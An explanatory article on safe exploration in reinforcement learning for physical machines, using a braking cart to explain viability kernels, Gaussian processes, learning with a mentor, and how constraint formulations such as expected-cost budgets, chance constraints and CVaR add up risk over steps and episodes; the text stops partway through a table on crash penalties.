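# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning on real physical systems

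## Why learning on a real machine needs prior knowledge

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to control a system by trial and error. At each step, the program, or learner, receives the *state* of the system, such as the angles and speeds of a robot arm's joints, and picks an *action*, such as the voltages on the arm's motors. It then receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the step went, and the system moves to its next state. The rule by which the learner chooses an action in each state is its *policy*, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward. On physical systems, learning is usually divided into *episodes*, each of which is one trial from a start state to an end or a reset. The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action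 and chance.

A learner that only repeats what has worked can miss something better, so it must also explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that seem less than ideal given current information but help the learner find out about its environment. Learners commonly explore by picking a random action now and then, or by treating untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. A bad action lowers the score in a video game, but it can crash a real helicopter.

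Model-free methods track which actions led to high reward in which states and shift the policy towards those actions, without predicting what the machine will do next. Model-based methods learn a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and test candidate policies in it before running one on the hardware. Much of the work on safety is model-based, because a learner that cannot predict the next state has few ways to anticipate a crash.

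### A cart that must stop before a wall

A cart rolls at 2 m/s towards a wall. The state is its distance from the wall and its speed, the action is the brake command, and an episode is one run. The reward is higher the closer the cart stops to the wall. Hitting the wall wrecks the cart, so contact with the wall is a *failure state*, a state the system must never enter. The designers estimate that full braking slows the cart by about 4 m/s², and they think the true value is between 3 and 5 m/s².

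At speed v and constant braking b, the cart needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At its full speed of 2 m/s, this is 0.40 m if b is 5 m/s², 0.50 m if b is 4, and 0.67 m if b is 3. Stopping closer to the wall earns more reward, so the learner keeps moving its braking point towards the wall. Suppose it assumes b is 4 and brakes fully from 0.55 m. If b is 4, the cart stops 5 cm short of the wall and earns a high reward. If b is 3, the cart hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s. That crash was unavoidable before braking began, because with b at 3, a cart moving at full speed 0.6 m from the wall has already left the viability kernel, the set of states from which failure can still be avoided forever.

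The stopping distance is hard to predict for two reasons. First, the brake's strength varies slightly from run to run with dust or temperature, and this *noise* remains however many runs the learner records. Second, the learner does not know the brake's average strength. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data, and more runs reduce it.

A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a statistical model of an unknown function that keeps the two apart. For every possible input it gives a mean prediction and a variance, which expresses the epistemic uncertainty at that point. Its main ingredient is a kernel k, a function that states how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formulas. With a prior mean m, noise variance σ² and a single measurement y₁ at the input z₁, they reduce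 to:

mean(z) = m(z) + [k(z, z₁) / (k(z₁, z₁) + σ²)] · (y₁ − m(z₁))

variance(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, z₁)² / (k(z₁, z₁) + σ²)

If the prior for deceleration under full braking has a mean of 4 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise from run to run is also 0.5, one stop that measures 3.4 moves the mean to 3.7 and cuts the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.35. Four stops that average 3.4 bring them to 3.52 and 0.22, though the noise in single stops stays at 0.5. The kernel also lets the learner update its estimates for inputs it has never tried. If gentle and full braking have a correlation of 0.8, with the same prior standard deviation and noise, one gentle stop lowers the standard deviation for full braking from 0.5 to 0.41. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, regard this ability to learn about states and actions before visiting them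 as critical for safety.

### Safety in every episode

Safe exploration means satisfying the safety constraints during every episode of learning. Vignola and colleagues write this as a condition on each episode's policy, which must respect the limit under the true dynamics even though the learner does not know them. This is much stricter than requiring only the final policy to be safe. A learner that wrecks forty carts and then stops correctly every time has still met the constraint at convergence, which is all that many algorithms for constrained problems guarantee. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) state that poor performance is tolerable during learning but unsafe behaviour is not.

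Moldovan and Abbeel gave the problem an early formal treatment. The exploration algorithms of the time had strong guarantees, but these assumed *ergodicity*, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake can be repaired. They objected that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. They instead required that if the experimenters recall the machine at a random time, some policy brings it home with at least a chosen probability. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known, so they enforced a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly and accepted slower exploration. They hoped the machine would behave like a novice helicopter pilot, who lifts off by a few centimetres, lands, and for a long time stays low enough that cutting the engine does no harm.

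*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes García and Fernández's 2015 survey of the field as centred on robustness in dangerous environments. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among the practical problems of AI safety and called it arguably the most studied of those they discussed. They granted that engineers often get by with hard-coded rules, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it comes too near the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for a program that runs a power grid. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated rover that mapped unknown terrain by starting from places known to be safe and using a Gaussian process to decide where it could go next.

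A simulator does not remove the difficulty, even though a simulated crash does no damage. Amodei and colleagues favoured moving as much exploration as possible into simulation, but expected that some would always remain for the real world, because a simulator cannot capture many complex situations perfectly. The cart's simulator, for example, needs a value for b. With b set to 4, a million simulated runs produce an excellent policy that brakes from just over 0.50 m, but none of those runs provides evidence about the real cart's brake. Training across all values from 3 to 5 gives a more careful policy, which is safe if the range is right, but that range came from the designers. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, also note that resets take almost no effort in simulation, while on real systems they often take manual work or are possible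 only in some states. For example, operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only in its early phases, before irreversible reactions occur.

### Two untried buttons

A machine with two buttons that nobody has pressed illustrates why the knowledge must come from outside. One button starts the machine and the other destroys it. The argument needs three premises.

1. Before the first press, the learner has no data that would differ between the world in which button A destroys the machine and the world in which B does.
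2. A policy can depend only on what the learner has observed and on what its designers built in. If they built in nothing about the buttons, the learner presses A with the same probability p in both worlds.
3. Pressing is the only source of evidence, and destruction is final.

The risk on the first press is then p in one world and 1 − p in the other, so it is at least a half in one of them. A better learning algorithm does not lower this risk, because learning begins only after the press. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Vignola and colleagues conclude more generally that safety without prior knowledge is ill-posed, because nobody can certify any policy as safe with no assumptions about the unknown dynamics.

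A learner can avoid harm by doing nothing only if doing nothing is safe, and knowing that it is safe is itself prior knowledge. For a cart already rolling toward a wall, it is not safe. Even when a safe pause exists, it is not enough by itself. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that can either abstain, for a certain reward of zero, or act, for a reward of at most 1 that may be arbitrarily negative. They prove that if every input is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall against the best choices goes to zero. Their own algorithm succeeds under two further assumptions, that acting is worthwhile in familiar situations and that the reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

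A learner can also start with very small actions and watch for signs of damage, roughly as a novice pilot does. This is good engineering, but it assumes that small actions have small effects, and the learner cannot safely test that assumption by acting.

A learner also needs to know which choice is safe, not only that a safe choice exists. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a state from which one of two routes is certain to lead the machine home, but the learner does not know which. Entering that state is unsafe because the learner might take the wrong route.

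### A learner that tries everything

The button argument concerns a single choice, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a result about a learner's whole lifetime in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their result applies to *strongly asymptotically optimal* learners. A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value attainable from that point on. Value here means expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The environment never restarts, need not be fully observable, and may contain traps. The result also requires the No Heaven Assumption, which says that, with probability 1, the learner's value in the true environment does not keep coming arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1.

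Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring forever in which following a fixed, computable course of action for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. If the event is the learner's destruction, the learner either gets destroyed or ends up unable to destroy itself even if it tried, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated. The result is slightly weaker for *weakly* asymptotically optimal learners, whose shortfall need only vanish on average over time. For them, the event either happens or stops being accessible with any regular frequency.

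The proof rests on a lemma that such a learner must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it tries some course of action only nine times. Another environment could be identical to the true one except that a tenth try brings maximal reward for ever. This environment is computable and agrees with everything the learner has seen, so the learner must approach optimal behaviour there too. But it never makes the tenth try, so it earns less than the maximum, which contradicts its optimality. A learner that must try everything infinitely often must also keep trying dangerous courses of action. If each attempt at one destroys the machine with probability of at least ε, the chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and under 1 per cent after 500.

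Asymptotic optimality is a weak requirement. A learner stuck in a trap meets it, because no policy could do better from inside the trap. The theorem is surprising because even this weak requirement leads to ruin. As a warning to engineers it is limited, since it gives no time for the ruin and applies only to learners that rule out no computable environment in advance. The cart's designers already supply prior knowledge by ruling out nearly all of these environments, such as one in which the tenth collision with the wall brings an enormous reward.

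### Asking for help

The third premise about the buttons was that pressing them is the only source of evidence. This is false if someone who knows the machine can point to the right button. Cohen and colleagues propose a learner called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

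Mentee reasons over all computable environments, which no real computer can do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid that kind of inference in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their setting, each round has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to keep the product of these probabilities over T rounds close to what the mentor would achieve. The learner may query the mentor, but the share of rounds with a query must go to zero as T grows. Their central assumption is *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with a loss of safety at most proportional to the distance between the two.

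The first result is that, in the worst case, any learner that asks this rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections, where the right action in one gives the learner no information about the next. The learner never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there, and the many small risks add up. The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are never catastrophic. For some such classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated. Under these conditions, the gap between the learner's and the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as T grows.

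Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended this to systems in which actions have irreversible effects and the learner must also earn reward. Under similar assumptions and without resets, both the reward lost relative to the mentor and the number of queries grow more slowly than T, but the rate is still poor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both grow as T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. The cart's state has two dimensions, which gives on the order of 100,000 queries in a million steps. With ten dimensions, the number is over 500,000. The method also needs exact distances between states to tell familiar states from unfamiliar ones, and the team does not consider it ready for practical use.

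Ebtekar and Cohen reach a faster rate with an idealised Bayesian learner. The learner treats a very large loss as possible, even though real rewards never fall below zero, which makes it avoid novelty. It also hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops too low. Over T steps, the reward it loses compared with its best mentor grows roughly as T to the power two-thirds. The guarantee assumes that the true environment is among the learner's candidates.

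All of these guarantees are relative to the mentor, so the learner will be careless if the mentor is. Amodei and colleagues also warned that exploratory actions may come too often or too fast for people to judge. The cart travels half a metre if a person hesitates for a quarter of a second, so its mentor would have to be another program, and someone would need grounds for trusting it.

### What engineers supply

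The most direct form of prior knowledge is a first safe policy. Brogat-Motte and colleagues show that safe learning cannot begin without at least one control known to be safe, and that one can be enough if the dynamics are smooth and there is a known way to reset the system. For the cart, "brake fully from 1.5 m" can serve as this first policy. It avoids the wall for any b above 1.33 m/s², which is far below the value the designers expect, and each run provides a measurement of the brake.

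A simulator helps when it comes with a bound on its error. Wendl and colleagues describe this as a nominal model together with a limit on how far the real dynamics may depart from it. For example, if the brake decelerates the machine at 4 m/s², give or take 1, the latest safe braking point is at 0.67 m, or somewhat earlier to allow for noise. Offline data, meaning records of earlier runs under a human driver or an older controller, can serve the same purpose. Engineers fit a model to the data and penalise the learner for leaving the range they cover. From fifty recorded stops at 1 m/s, engineers can learn a good deal about the brake at that speed. Whether they can infer anything about 2 m/s depends on smoothness, the assumption that similar states and actions have similar effects, which later sections define precisely for GPs. Smoothness lets a learner work upwards from 1 m/s in small steps.

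In practice, methods combine these forms. Vignola and colleagues assume a prior model with bounded error and at least one policy that stays within the safety limit, with a margin, under all the dynamics the prior allows. If the bound is wrong, the learner may get no warning. Suppose b is really 2.5. The cart then needs 0.80 m to stop, and a learner that brakes from 0.67 m because it assumes b is between 3 and 5 hits the wall on its first run. Brogat-Motte and colleagues advise overestimating such bounds when they are unknown, even though this slows exploration. A team that assumed only that b is at least 2 would start braking from 1 m, stop about 20 cm short of the wall, and learn from that run that the brake is weaker than expected.

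## What a safety constraint says and how its risk adds up

A team that starts by braking the cart from 1 m still has to decide which safety rule the learner must follow as it moves closer to the wall. The team could forbid any contact, accept contact in one run out of a hundred, or limit the average damage per run. A policy can satisfy one of these rules and break another. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways of writing such a rule and find little earlier work on how they relate. Here, s_h and a_h are the state and action at step h, an episode runs from step 0 to step H, and F is the set of failure states.

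### Failure states and the viability kernel

The strictest rule forbids failure at every step:

P(s_h ∈ F) = 0 for every h from 0 to H

Wachi and colleagues give a more general version, in which a cost c(s_h, a_h) must stay at or below a threshold with probability 1 at each step. The threshold may change over time, as the speed limit does for a car driving along a road.

Checking at each step that the cart has not touched the wall is not enough to prevent a collision. Suppose the brake gives exactly 4 m/s² and the cart is moving at 2 m/s, 0.4 m from the wall. It needs 0.5 m to stop, so even under full braking it hits the wall about 0.28 seconds later, at 0.89 m/s. If the controller acts 20 times a second, the cart will pass five more checks before the collision, even though no action can prevent it.

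Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, handle this with the viability kernel, which they write formally as:

V = {s : starting from s, some policy keeps the system out of F for all time}

For the cart, V contains the states in which the distance to the wall is greater than v²/(2b). A system that leaves V will fail within a finite time whatever it does, so never failing and never leaving V are the same requirement. Framing the requirement as staying in V is more useful to a controller, which can still prevent failure if warned at the edge of V. But the edge depends on b, so a learner that doesn't know b precisely can't be sure exactly which states are viable.

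Massiani and colleagues define the kernel for systems without noise. With noise, it may be impossible to reduce the probability of a violation to exactly zero. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, point out that there is usually some chance of a disturbance large enough to push a vehicle out of its safe region. Suppose the cart's deceleration varies from run to run, following a normal distribution with a known mean of 4 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Full braking from 0.67 m then ends in a collision in 2.3 per cent of runs. The figure falls to 0.13 per cent from 0.80 m and 0.003 per cent from 1 m, but no distance brings it to zero.

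A normal distribution has no minimum, but a real brake's strength does, so a team could plan for that minimum instead. Wang and Gros (2022) warn in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* that such hard limits can make a controller very conservative or leave it with no admissible policy. The other kinds of constraint therefore allow some risk, and they differ in how that risk is measured.

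### A budget for the expected cost

The most popular formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). The learner maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost of an episode within a budget d:

E[ Σ γ^h c(s_h, a_h) ] ≤ d, summed over h from 0 to H

The cost c is never negative. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later costs count for less, except at γ = 1, where all costs count equally. Wachi and colleagues say this form is popular because it resembles the reward objective. When rewards and costs share a discount factor, the value of the combined signal r + λc is the value of r plus λ times the value of c, so methods built for rewards can handle costs with little change.

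The budget's weakness is that it limits only the average cost. Suppose a rubber bumper protects the wall, so that a light touch does little harm, and the cost is the kinetic energy lost in the collision, as in the race-car test that Vignola and colleagues ran. Energy grows with the square of speed, so a crash at 2 m/s has a hundred times the cost of a touch at 0.2 m/s. If the light touch has a cost of 1, a policy that touches the bumper at 0.2 m/s in every run has an expected cost of 1. A policy that stops clear of the wall in 99 runs out of 100 and crashes at 2 m/s in the other has the same expected cost, so a budget of 1 allows both policies.

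Vignola and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to this expectation, so a single run may still exceed d. They also note that experimenters can only estimate the expectation, by averaging over a finite number of runs. For the policy that crashes once in a hundred runs, twenty test runs have an 82 per cent chance of containing no crash, which would make the estimated cost zero.

Averages can also hide differences within an episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths through a task that assigns a cost of 1 to every step inside a forbidden zone. The paths have similar total costs, but one stays in the zone for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. They consider long stays more harmful than brief ones, and less informative about where the boundary lies. Their alternative measure is based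 on the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps, as a share of the path's length. In one of their tasks, a learner finished training with a lower average cost than two rivals (3.3, against 7.0 and 9.4), but it had the worst unsafe stretches of the three in every phase of training.

### Limits on probability and on the worst runs

A *joint chance constraint* limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the whole episode:

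P(s_h ∈ F for at least one h) ≤ δ

Here δ is the risk tolerance. Mission planners often think in these terms. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) reports that ground operators decided on course corrections for two Mars rovers by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91 per cent for Spirit and 96 per cent for Opportunity. Wang and Gros found that some authors use the word "joint" for several conditions at a single step, others for the entire mission, and others for the short period over which a controller plans ahead. They write "mission-wide" to avoid the confusion.

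A chance constraint counts failures and takes no account of how bad they are. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure widely used in finance, does take severity into account, because it averages the cost over the worst share α of outcomes. Let Z be the total cost of a run, and let VaR_u(Z), the value at risk, be the cost that at most a share u of runs exceed. Then:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫ VaR_u(Z) du, integrated over u from 0 to α

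*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this form for rewards, where the worst outcomes are the lowest. Eckel and colleagues define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above VaR_α. The two definitions agree when costs vary continuously, but can differ when a cost takes only a few values, as it does for the cart. If one run in a hundred costs 100 and the rest cost nothing, the integral gives an average cost of 20 for the worst 5 per cent of runs. Eckel and colleagues' definition gives 1, because VaR is zero and every run counts as part of the tail.

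The two policies with the bumper compare as follows, with CVaR taken from the integral.

| Measure | Touches at 0.2 m/s in every run | Crashes at 2 m/s in 1 run of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of any contact | 100% | 1% |
| Probability of contact above 1 m/s | 0% | 1% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of runs | 1 | 100 |

The second policy is far safer by the probability of any contact but far more dangerous by CVaR. The result under the chance constraint also reverses if the designers count only contact above 1 m/s as failure, so the choice of F matters as much as the choice of δ. *SteinGate* (2026) considers an expected-cost limit insufficient for many safety-critical uses and, like CVaR, gives high-cost runs more weight. It passes each run's total cost through a function before averaging, and the function can rise steeply near the limit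 so that these runs dominate the average.

Designers can also require the total cost of a run to stay within a limit ξ with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues show that this becomes a rule for single steps if the learner tracks how much of the limit is left. Without discounting, a cart with a limit of 5 has 4 left after one light touch, and at each step it may take only actions that cost no more than what is left. This limit allows the policy with the light touches and rules out the one with the rare crash.

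When failing costs less than trying to stay safe, a chance constraint can favour a policy that fails on purpose in some runs. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a single decision. Doing nothing has zero cost and always ends in an unsafe state, while acting has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time. If the designers require only a 25 per cent chance of safety, the lowest-cost policy chooses between the two at random with equal probability. It is safe exactly 25 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 0.5. A policy that always acted would be safe twice as often, and a safe run has a cost of 1 under either policy. The random policy therefore lowers the cost only of runs that fail, where the saving is of no use, as when a quadcopter uses less battery but crashes.

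Schmid and colleagues propose minimising the cost of safe runs alone. In their simulation of a delivery robot that had to succeed with a probability of 60 per cent, the standard policy sometimes abandoned the delivery because failing had a lower cost. Their version reduced the average cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7. Ordinary chance constraints still make sense where a violation is mild and reversible, such as a room that gets a few degrees too warm. They are less suitable for a machine that can wreck itself, because a tolerance of 10 per cent allows the policy to fail in 10 per cent of runs whenever failing lowers the cost.

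### When an expected cost is a failure probability

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the cost so that its expected value equals the probability of failure. They treat failure as *absorbing*, meaning that the episode ends there and the system never returns to normal operation, and they assign a cost of 1 on failure and nothing otherwise. The total cost of an episode is therefore 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not, and the mean of such a quantity is the probability that it is 1. They used this to control a feed tank in a chemical plant, where the tank's level and concentrations had to stay within limits throughout a run with a chosen probability.

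The expected cost equals the probability of a crash only if the learner incurs the cost at most once per episode. If the episode continues after the crash and each step against the wall costs 1, a cart that rests there for twenty steps accumulates a cost of 20. The expected cost then overstates the probability, which errs on the side of caution.

Discounting causes an error in the other direction. Suppose a cart starts 20 m from the wall at 2 m/s, with a controller that acts 20 times a second. It reaches the wall at about step 200, and with γ = 0.99 a crash at that step counts as 0.99^200, or 0.13. If the team sets a budget of 0.01 and believes that it has limited crashes to 1 per cent of runs, it has allowed them in about 7.5 per cent. If the cart started 10 m away, the same crash would come at about step 100 and count as 0.37, so a learner can lower its discounted risk just by crashing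 later.

Geibel and Wysotzki prove that the discounted risk is never greater than the true, undiscounted risk, so any error makes a policy look safer than it is. But their learning algorithm may oscillate when the reward is discounted and the risk is not, and using the same discount factor for both prevents this. They therefore train on the discounted risk and check the undiscounted risk against the limit, which requires keeping both estimates for every state.

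Discounting does not weaken a safety constraint whose budget is exactly zero. Massiani and colleagues show that, in a system without noise, the discounted risk of a run that fails at time t is e^(−t/τ), where the constant τ sets how quickly later events lose weight. This risk is small for late failures but is zero only if the system never fails. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses the same fact for systems with noise. Because costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that the probability of a run with any positive cost is zero. The paper contrasts this with the positive budgets used in most earlier research. However, it applies the zero budget only to the deployed policy and assumes that training takes place where violations do no damage.

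### From one step to a whole episode

A limit on each step can leave a surprisingly large risk for the episode. Suppose an episode has 25 steps and each is safe with a probability of 99 per cent. How safe the episode is depends on how the failures at different steps are related, and the only general bound comes from *Boole's inequality*, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities:

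P(failure at any step) ≤ Σ P(failure at step h) = 25 × 0.01 = 0.25

If each of an episode's 25 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the whole episode has at least a 75 per cent chance. If the steps are independent, the figure is 0.99^25, or 78 per cent. If they always fail together, for example because of a faulty sensor, it is 99 per cent. Steps on a physical system are rarely independent because each state depends on the one before, and Wang and Gros cite this correlation as the reason limits on single steps cannot simply replace a limit on the mission.

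The phrase "1 per cent per step" is ambiguous for a failure that ends the run. It could mean that the cart has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the wall at each step it reaches, which gives 78 per cent safety over 25 steps. It could mean a 1 per cent chance that the *first* contact comes at step h. Only one contact can be the first, so the probabilities add exactly and safety is 75 per cent. Or it could mean a 1 per cent chance that the cart is in a crashed state at step h. A crashed cart stays crashed, so the figure for the last step covers the whole episode and safety is 99 per cent. Schmid and colleagues use this property to reduce a condition on every step to a condition on the final state. For failures that a system can recover from, they add a variable that records whether one has occurred.

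Boole's inequality also connects chance constraints with cost budgets. Ono, Pavone and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to every step spent in F. The expected total cost is then the sum of the per-step probabilities, so any policy that keeps it below δ also satisfies the joint chance constraint. But a policy that exceeds this budget may still satisfy the constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and aerial robots, likewise notes that a well-chosen cost can imply the probability limit without being equivalent to it. Ono, Pavone and colleagues add that those responsible for a mission usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure rather than an arbitrary penalty.

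The amount of unnecessary caution depends on the size of the bound and on how strongly the steps are correlated. If failures at different steps are independent, the bound exceeds the true probability by an amount of order δ². The gap is nearly 3 percentage points for a bound of 25 per cent, but about 0.005 points for a bound of 1 per cent. It can be much wider when the steps are strongly correlated. Suppose a drone drifts past a pillar while its controller checks the position 25 times. If the controller checks 100 times along the same path, the sum of the per-step probabilities grows about fourfold, though the chance of a collision hardly changes.

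Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control via Path Integral and Finite Difference Methods*, warn that such bounds can produce overly cautious policies or make a solvable problem appear to have no solution. They avoid the bound by ending each trajectory when it first leaves the safe region and recording only whether it left. This extends Geibel and Wysotzki's single penalty for failure to continuous time and gives the failure probability without approximation.

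### Dividing the risk among the steps

A planner that relies on Boole's inequality must decide how much of the total risk each step may use. The simplest choice is an equal split, so a tolerance of 10 per cent over 25 steps allows 0.4 per cent per step. Most of the cart's allowance goes unused because the cart has almost no chance of touching the wall while it is far away, but 0.4 per cent is restrictive in the last few steps.

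Ono and Williams proposed *risk allocation* in 2008 to make use of the idle share. The planner chooses a separate limit for each step along with the control actions:

P(s_h ∈ F) ≤ δ_h for every h, with Σ δ_h ≤ δ

Any such choice satisfies the joint constraint, by the same inequality. Suppose the cart comes close enough to the wall to have a significant risk of hitting it in only five of the 25 steps. The planner can allow a 2 per cent risk in each of those steps and almost none in the others. If the error in the cart's position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a limit of 0.4 per cent requires a margin of 13.3 cm from the wall, and a limit of 2 per cent requires 10.3 cm, so the cart can stop 3 cm closer with the same guarantee for the episode.

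Ono, Williams and Blackmore built a planner on this idea for vehicles with linear dynamics and normally distributed errors. Its user can set different tolerances for different kinds of failure. In one example, a small passenger aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford via a scenic area. The plan allows a 1 per cent chance of missing one of these goals, but only a 0.0001 per cent chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. When the timetable is fixed and there are no obstacles to fly around, choosing the risk limits and the controls together is a convex problem, which computers can solve reliably. Obstacles and flexible timetables require a search over many such problems.

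### From one episode to a training run

Risk adds up across episodes in the same way, and for a learner that repeats its trials this is often the larger effect. With a tolerance of 10 per cent per episode, the probability of at least one failure over 15 independent episodes is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79 per cent. If a failure destroys the only cart, the team will probably never finish the training run. The next table shows what a tolerance means at each level, assuming 25 steps per episode, 15 episodes per run and independent failures.

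| Stated tolerance | Risk per step | Risk per episode | Risk per training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per step | 1% | 22% | 98% |
| 10% per episode | 0.42% | 10% | 79% |
| 10% per training run | 0.028% | 0.70% | 10% |

A tolerance of 10 per cent over the whole training run is thus about 36 times as strict, per step, as a tolerance of 1 per cent at each step. A guarantee is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what unit it covers, such as a step or a whole run, and how many times that unit is repeated.

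Real episodes rarely carry equal risk. A cautious first policy may be much safer than average, with the risk rising as the learner moves its braking point towards the wall and falling again as it learns the brake's strength. A team can divide risk among episodes as a planner does among steps, allowing more in the trials that teach the learner most. Failures in different episodes may also share a cause. If the brake is weaker than modelled, every episode that relies on the model is at risk, and multiplying 0.9 by itself fifteen times no longer gives the chance that all fifteen episodes are safe.

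### Two probabilities with the same letter

A shared cause of this kind has its own probability, which papers also tend to call δ. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, δ is the accepted chance that the robot leaves the safe set during an episode. In the work of Vignola and colleagues, δ concerns the learner's knowledge. They maintain a *confidence set* of dynamics models that the data and prior assumptions do not rule out, and with probability at least 1 − δ this set contains the true dynamics in all episodes at once. Their method also draws a finite number of sample models, and with probability at least 1 − δ at least one of these is close to the true dynamics. Together, these bounds give a probability of at least 1 − 2δ that every policy the learner runs keeps its expected cost within d, though lowering δ does not reduce d itself.

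Let η be the total chance that the learner's knowledge is wrong, so that η = 2δ for Vignola and colleagues, and let ε be the largest chance of failure in one episode when the knowledge is right. If the cost is a single undiscounted charge of 1 on an absorbing failure, ε is simply the budget d. For N episodes:

P(at least one failure) ≤ η + N·ε

With η at 5 per cent, ε at 1 per cent and 15 episodes, the bound is 20 per cent, of which 5 comes from the first term and 15 from the second. "95 per cent confidence" covers only the first term, so it does not mean that the cart survives training with a probability of 95 per cent. The first term does not grow with N, because the confidence statement covers all episodes together. The second term grows because noise can cause a failure in any episode.

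Vignola and colleagues also describe a variant in which the learner draws new sample models before each episode. Each draw could miss the true system, so they apply risk allocation to errors in the learner's models too, dividing δ among the episodes. Counting from n = 0, episode n receives 6δ/(π²(n + 1)²), which gives 61 per cent of δ to the first episode and 15 per cent to the second. Over infinitely many episodes, the shares add up to δ.

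The two events also have different consequences. If the confidence set contains the true value, ε still limits how often noise causes a failure, but otherwise the guarantee places no limit on failure. Suppose b is assumed to be between 3 and 5 m/s², and the cart brakes as late as that range allows. If b is really 2.5 m/s², the cart will, ignoring noise, hit the wall in every run, despite a tolerance of 1 per cent per episode.

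## Infinite costs, finite penalties and limits on probability

A reinforcement learner maximises a single number, its total reward, whereas a safety constraint is a condition that a policy either meets or breaks. The simplest way to combine the two is to subtract a *penalty* from the reward when the system fails. Sometimes a penalty can express "never fail" or "fail in at most 1 per cent of runs", so any ordinary learning algorithm can handle safety without a separate constraint. This depends on whether the system is noisy, how gradually the risk rises with the reward, and whether the designers accept any risk at all.

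### An infinite cost demands zero risk

Suppose a policy earns an expected reward R, fails with probability p, and loses M points if it fails, which can happen at most once per episode. Its expected score is R − M·p. If M is infinite, any policy with p above zero scores minus infinity, no matter how small p is or how large R is. A policy with p = 0 never loses the points, so it scores R. If at least one such policy exists, the learner therefore chooses the one with the highest R, just as it would under the constraint P(failure) = 0. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) gives the same equivalence for limits on accumulated cost. If every run that exceeds the limit receives an infinite penalty, the learner must find a policy under which such runs have zero probability.

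The equivalence does not help when every policy carries some risk. The cart with normally distributed braking strength has some chance of hitting the wall from any braking point, though the chance is hundreds of times smaller from 1 m than from 0.67 m. With an infinite cost, braking at either distance scores minus infinity, and so does never braking. The learner therefore cannot rank these policies or improve its score by changing its behavior.

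### A very large finite penalty

A large finite penalty makes the policies comparable again. Suppose the cart loses one point of reward for each centimetre farther from the wall that it starts braking. The best braking point then depends on the crash penalty as follows.

| Penalty for a crash | Best braking point | Risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| about 200 | 0.67 m | 2.3% |
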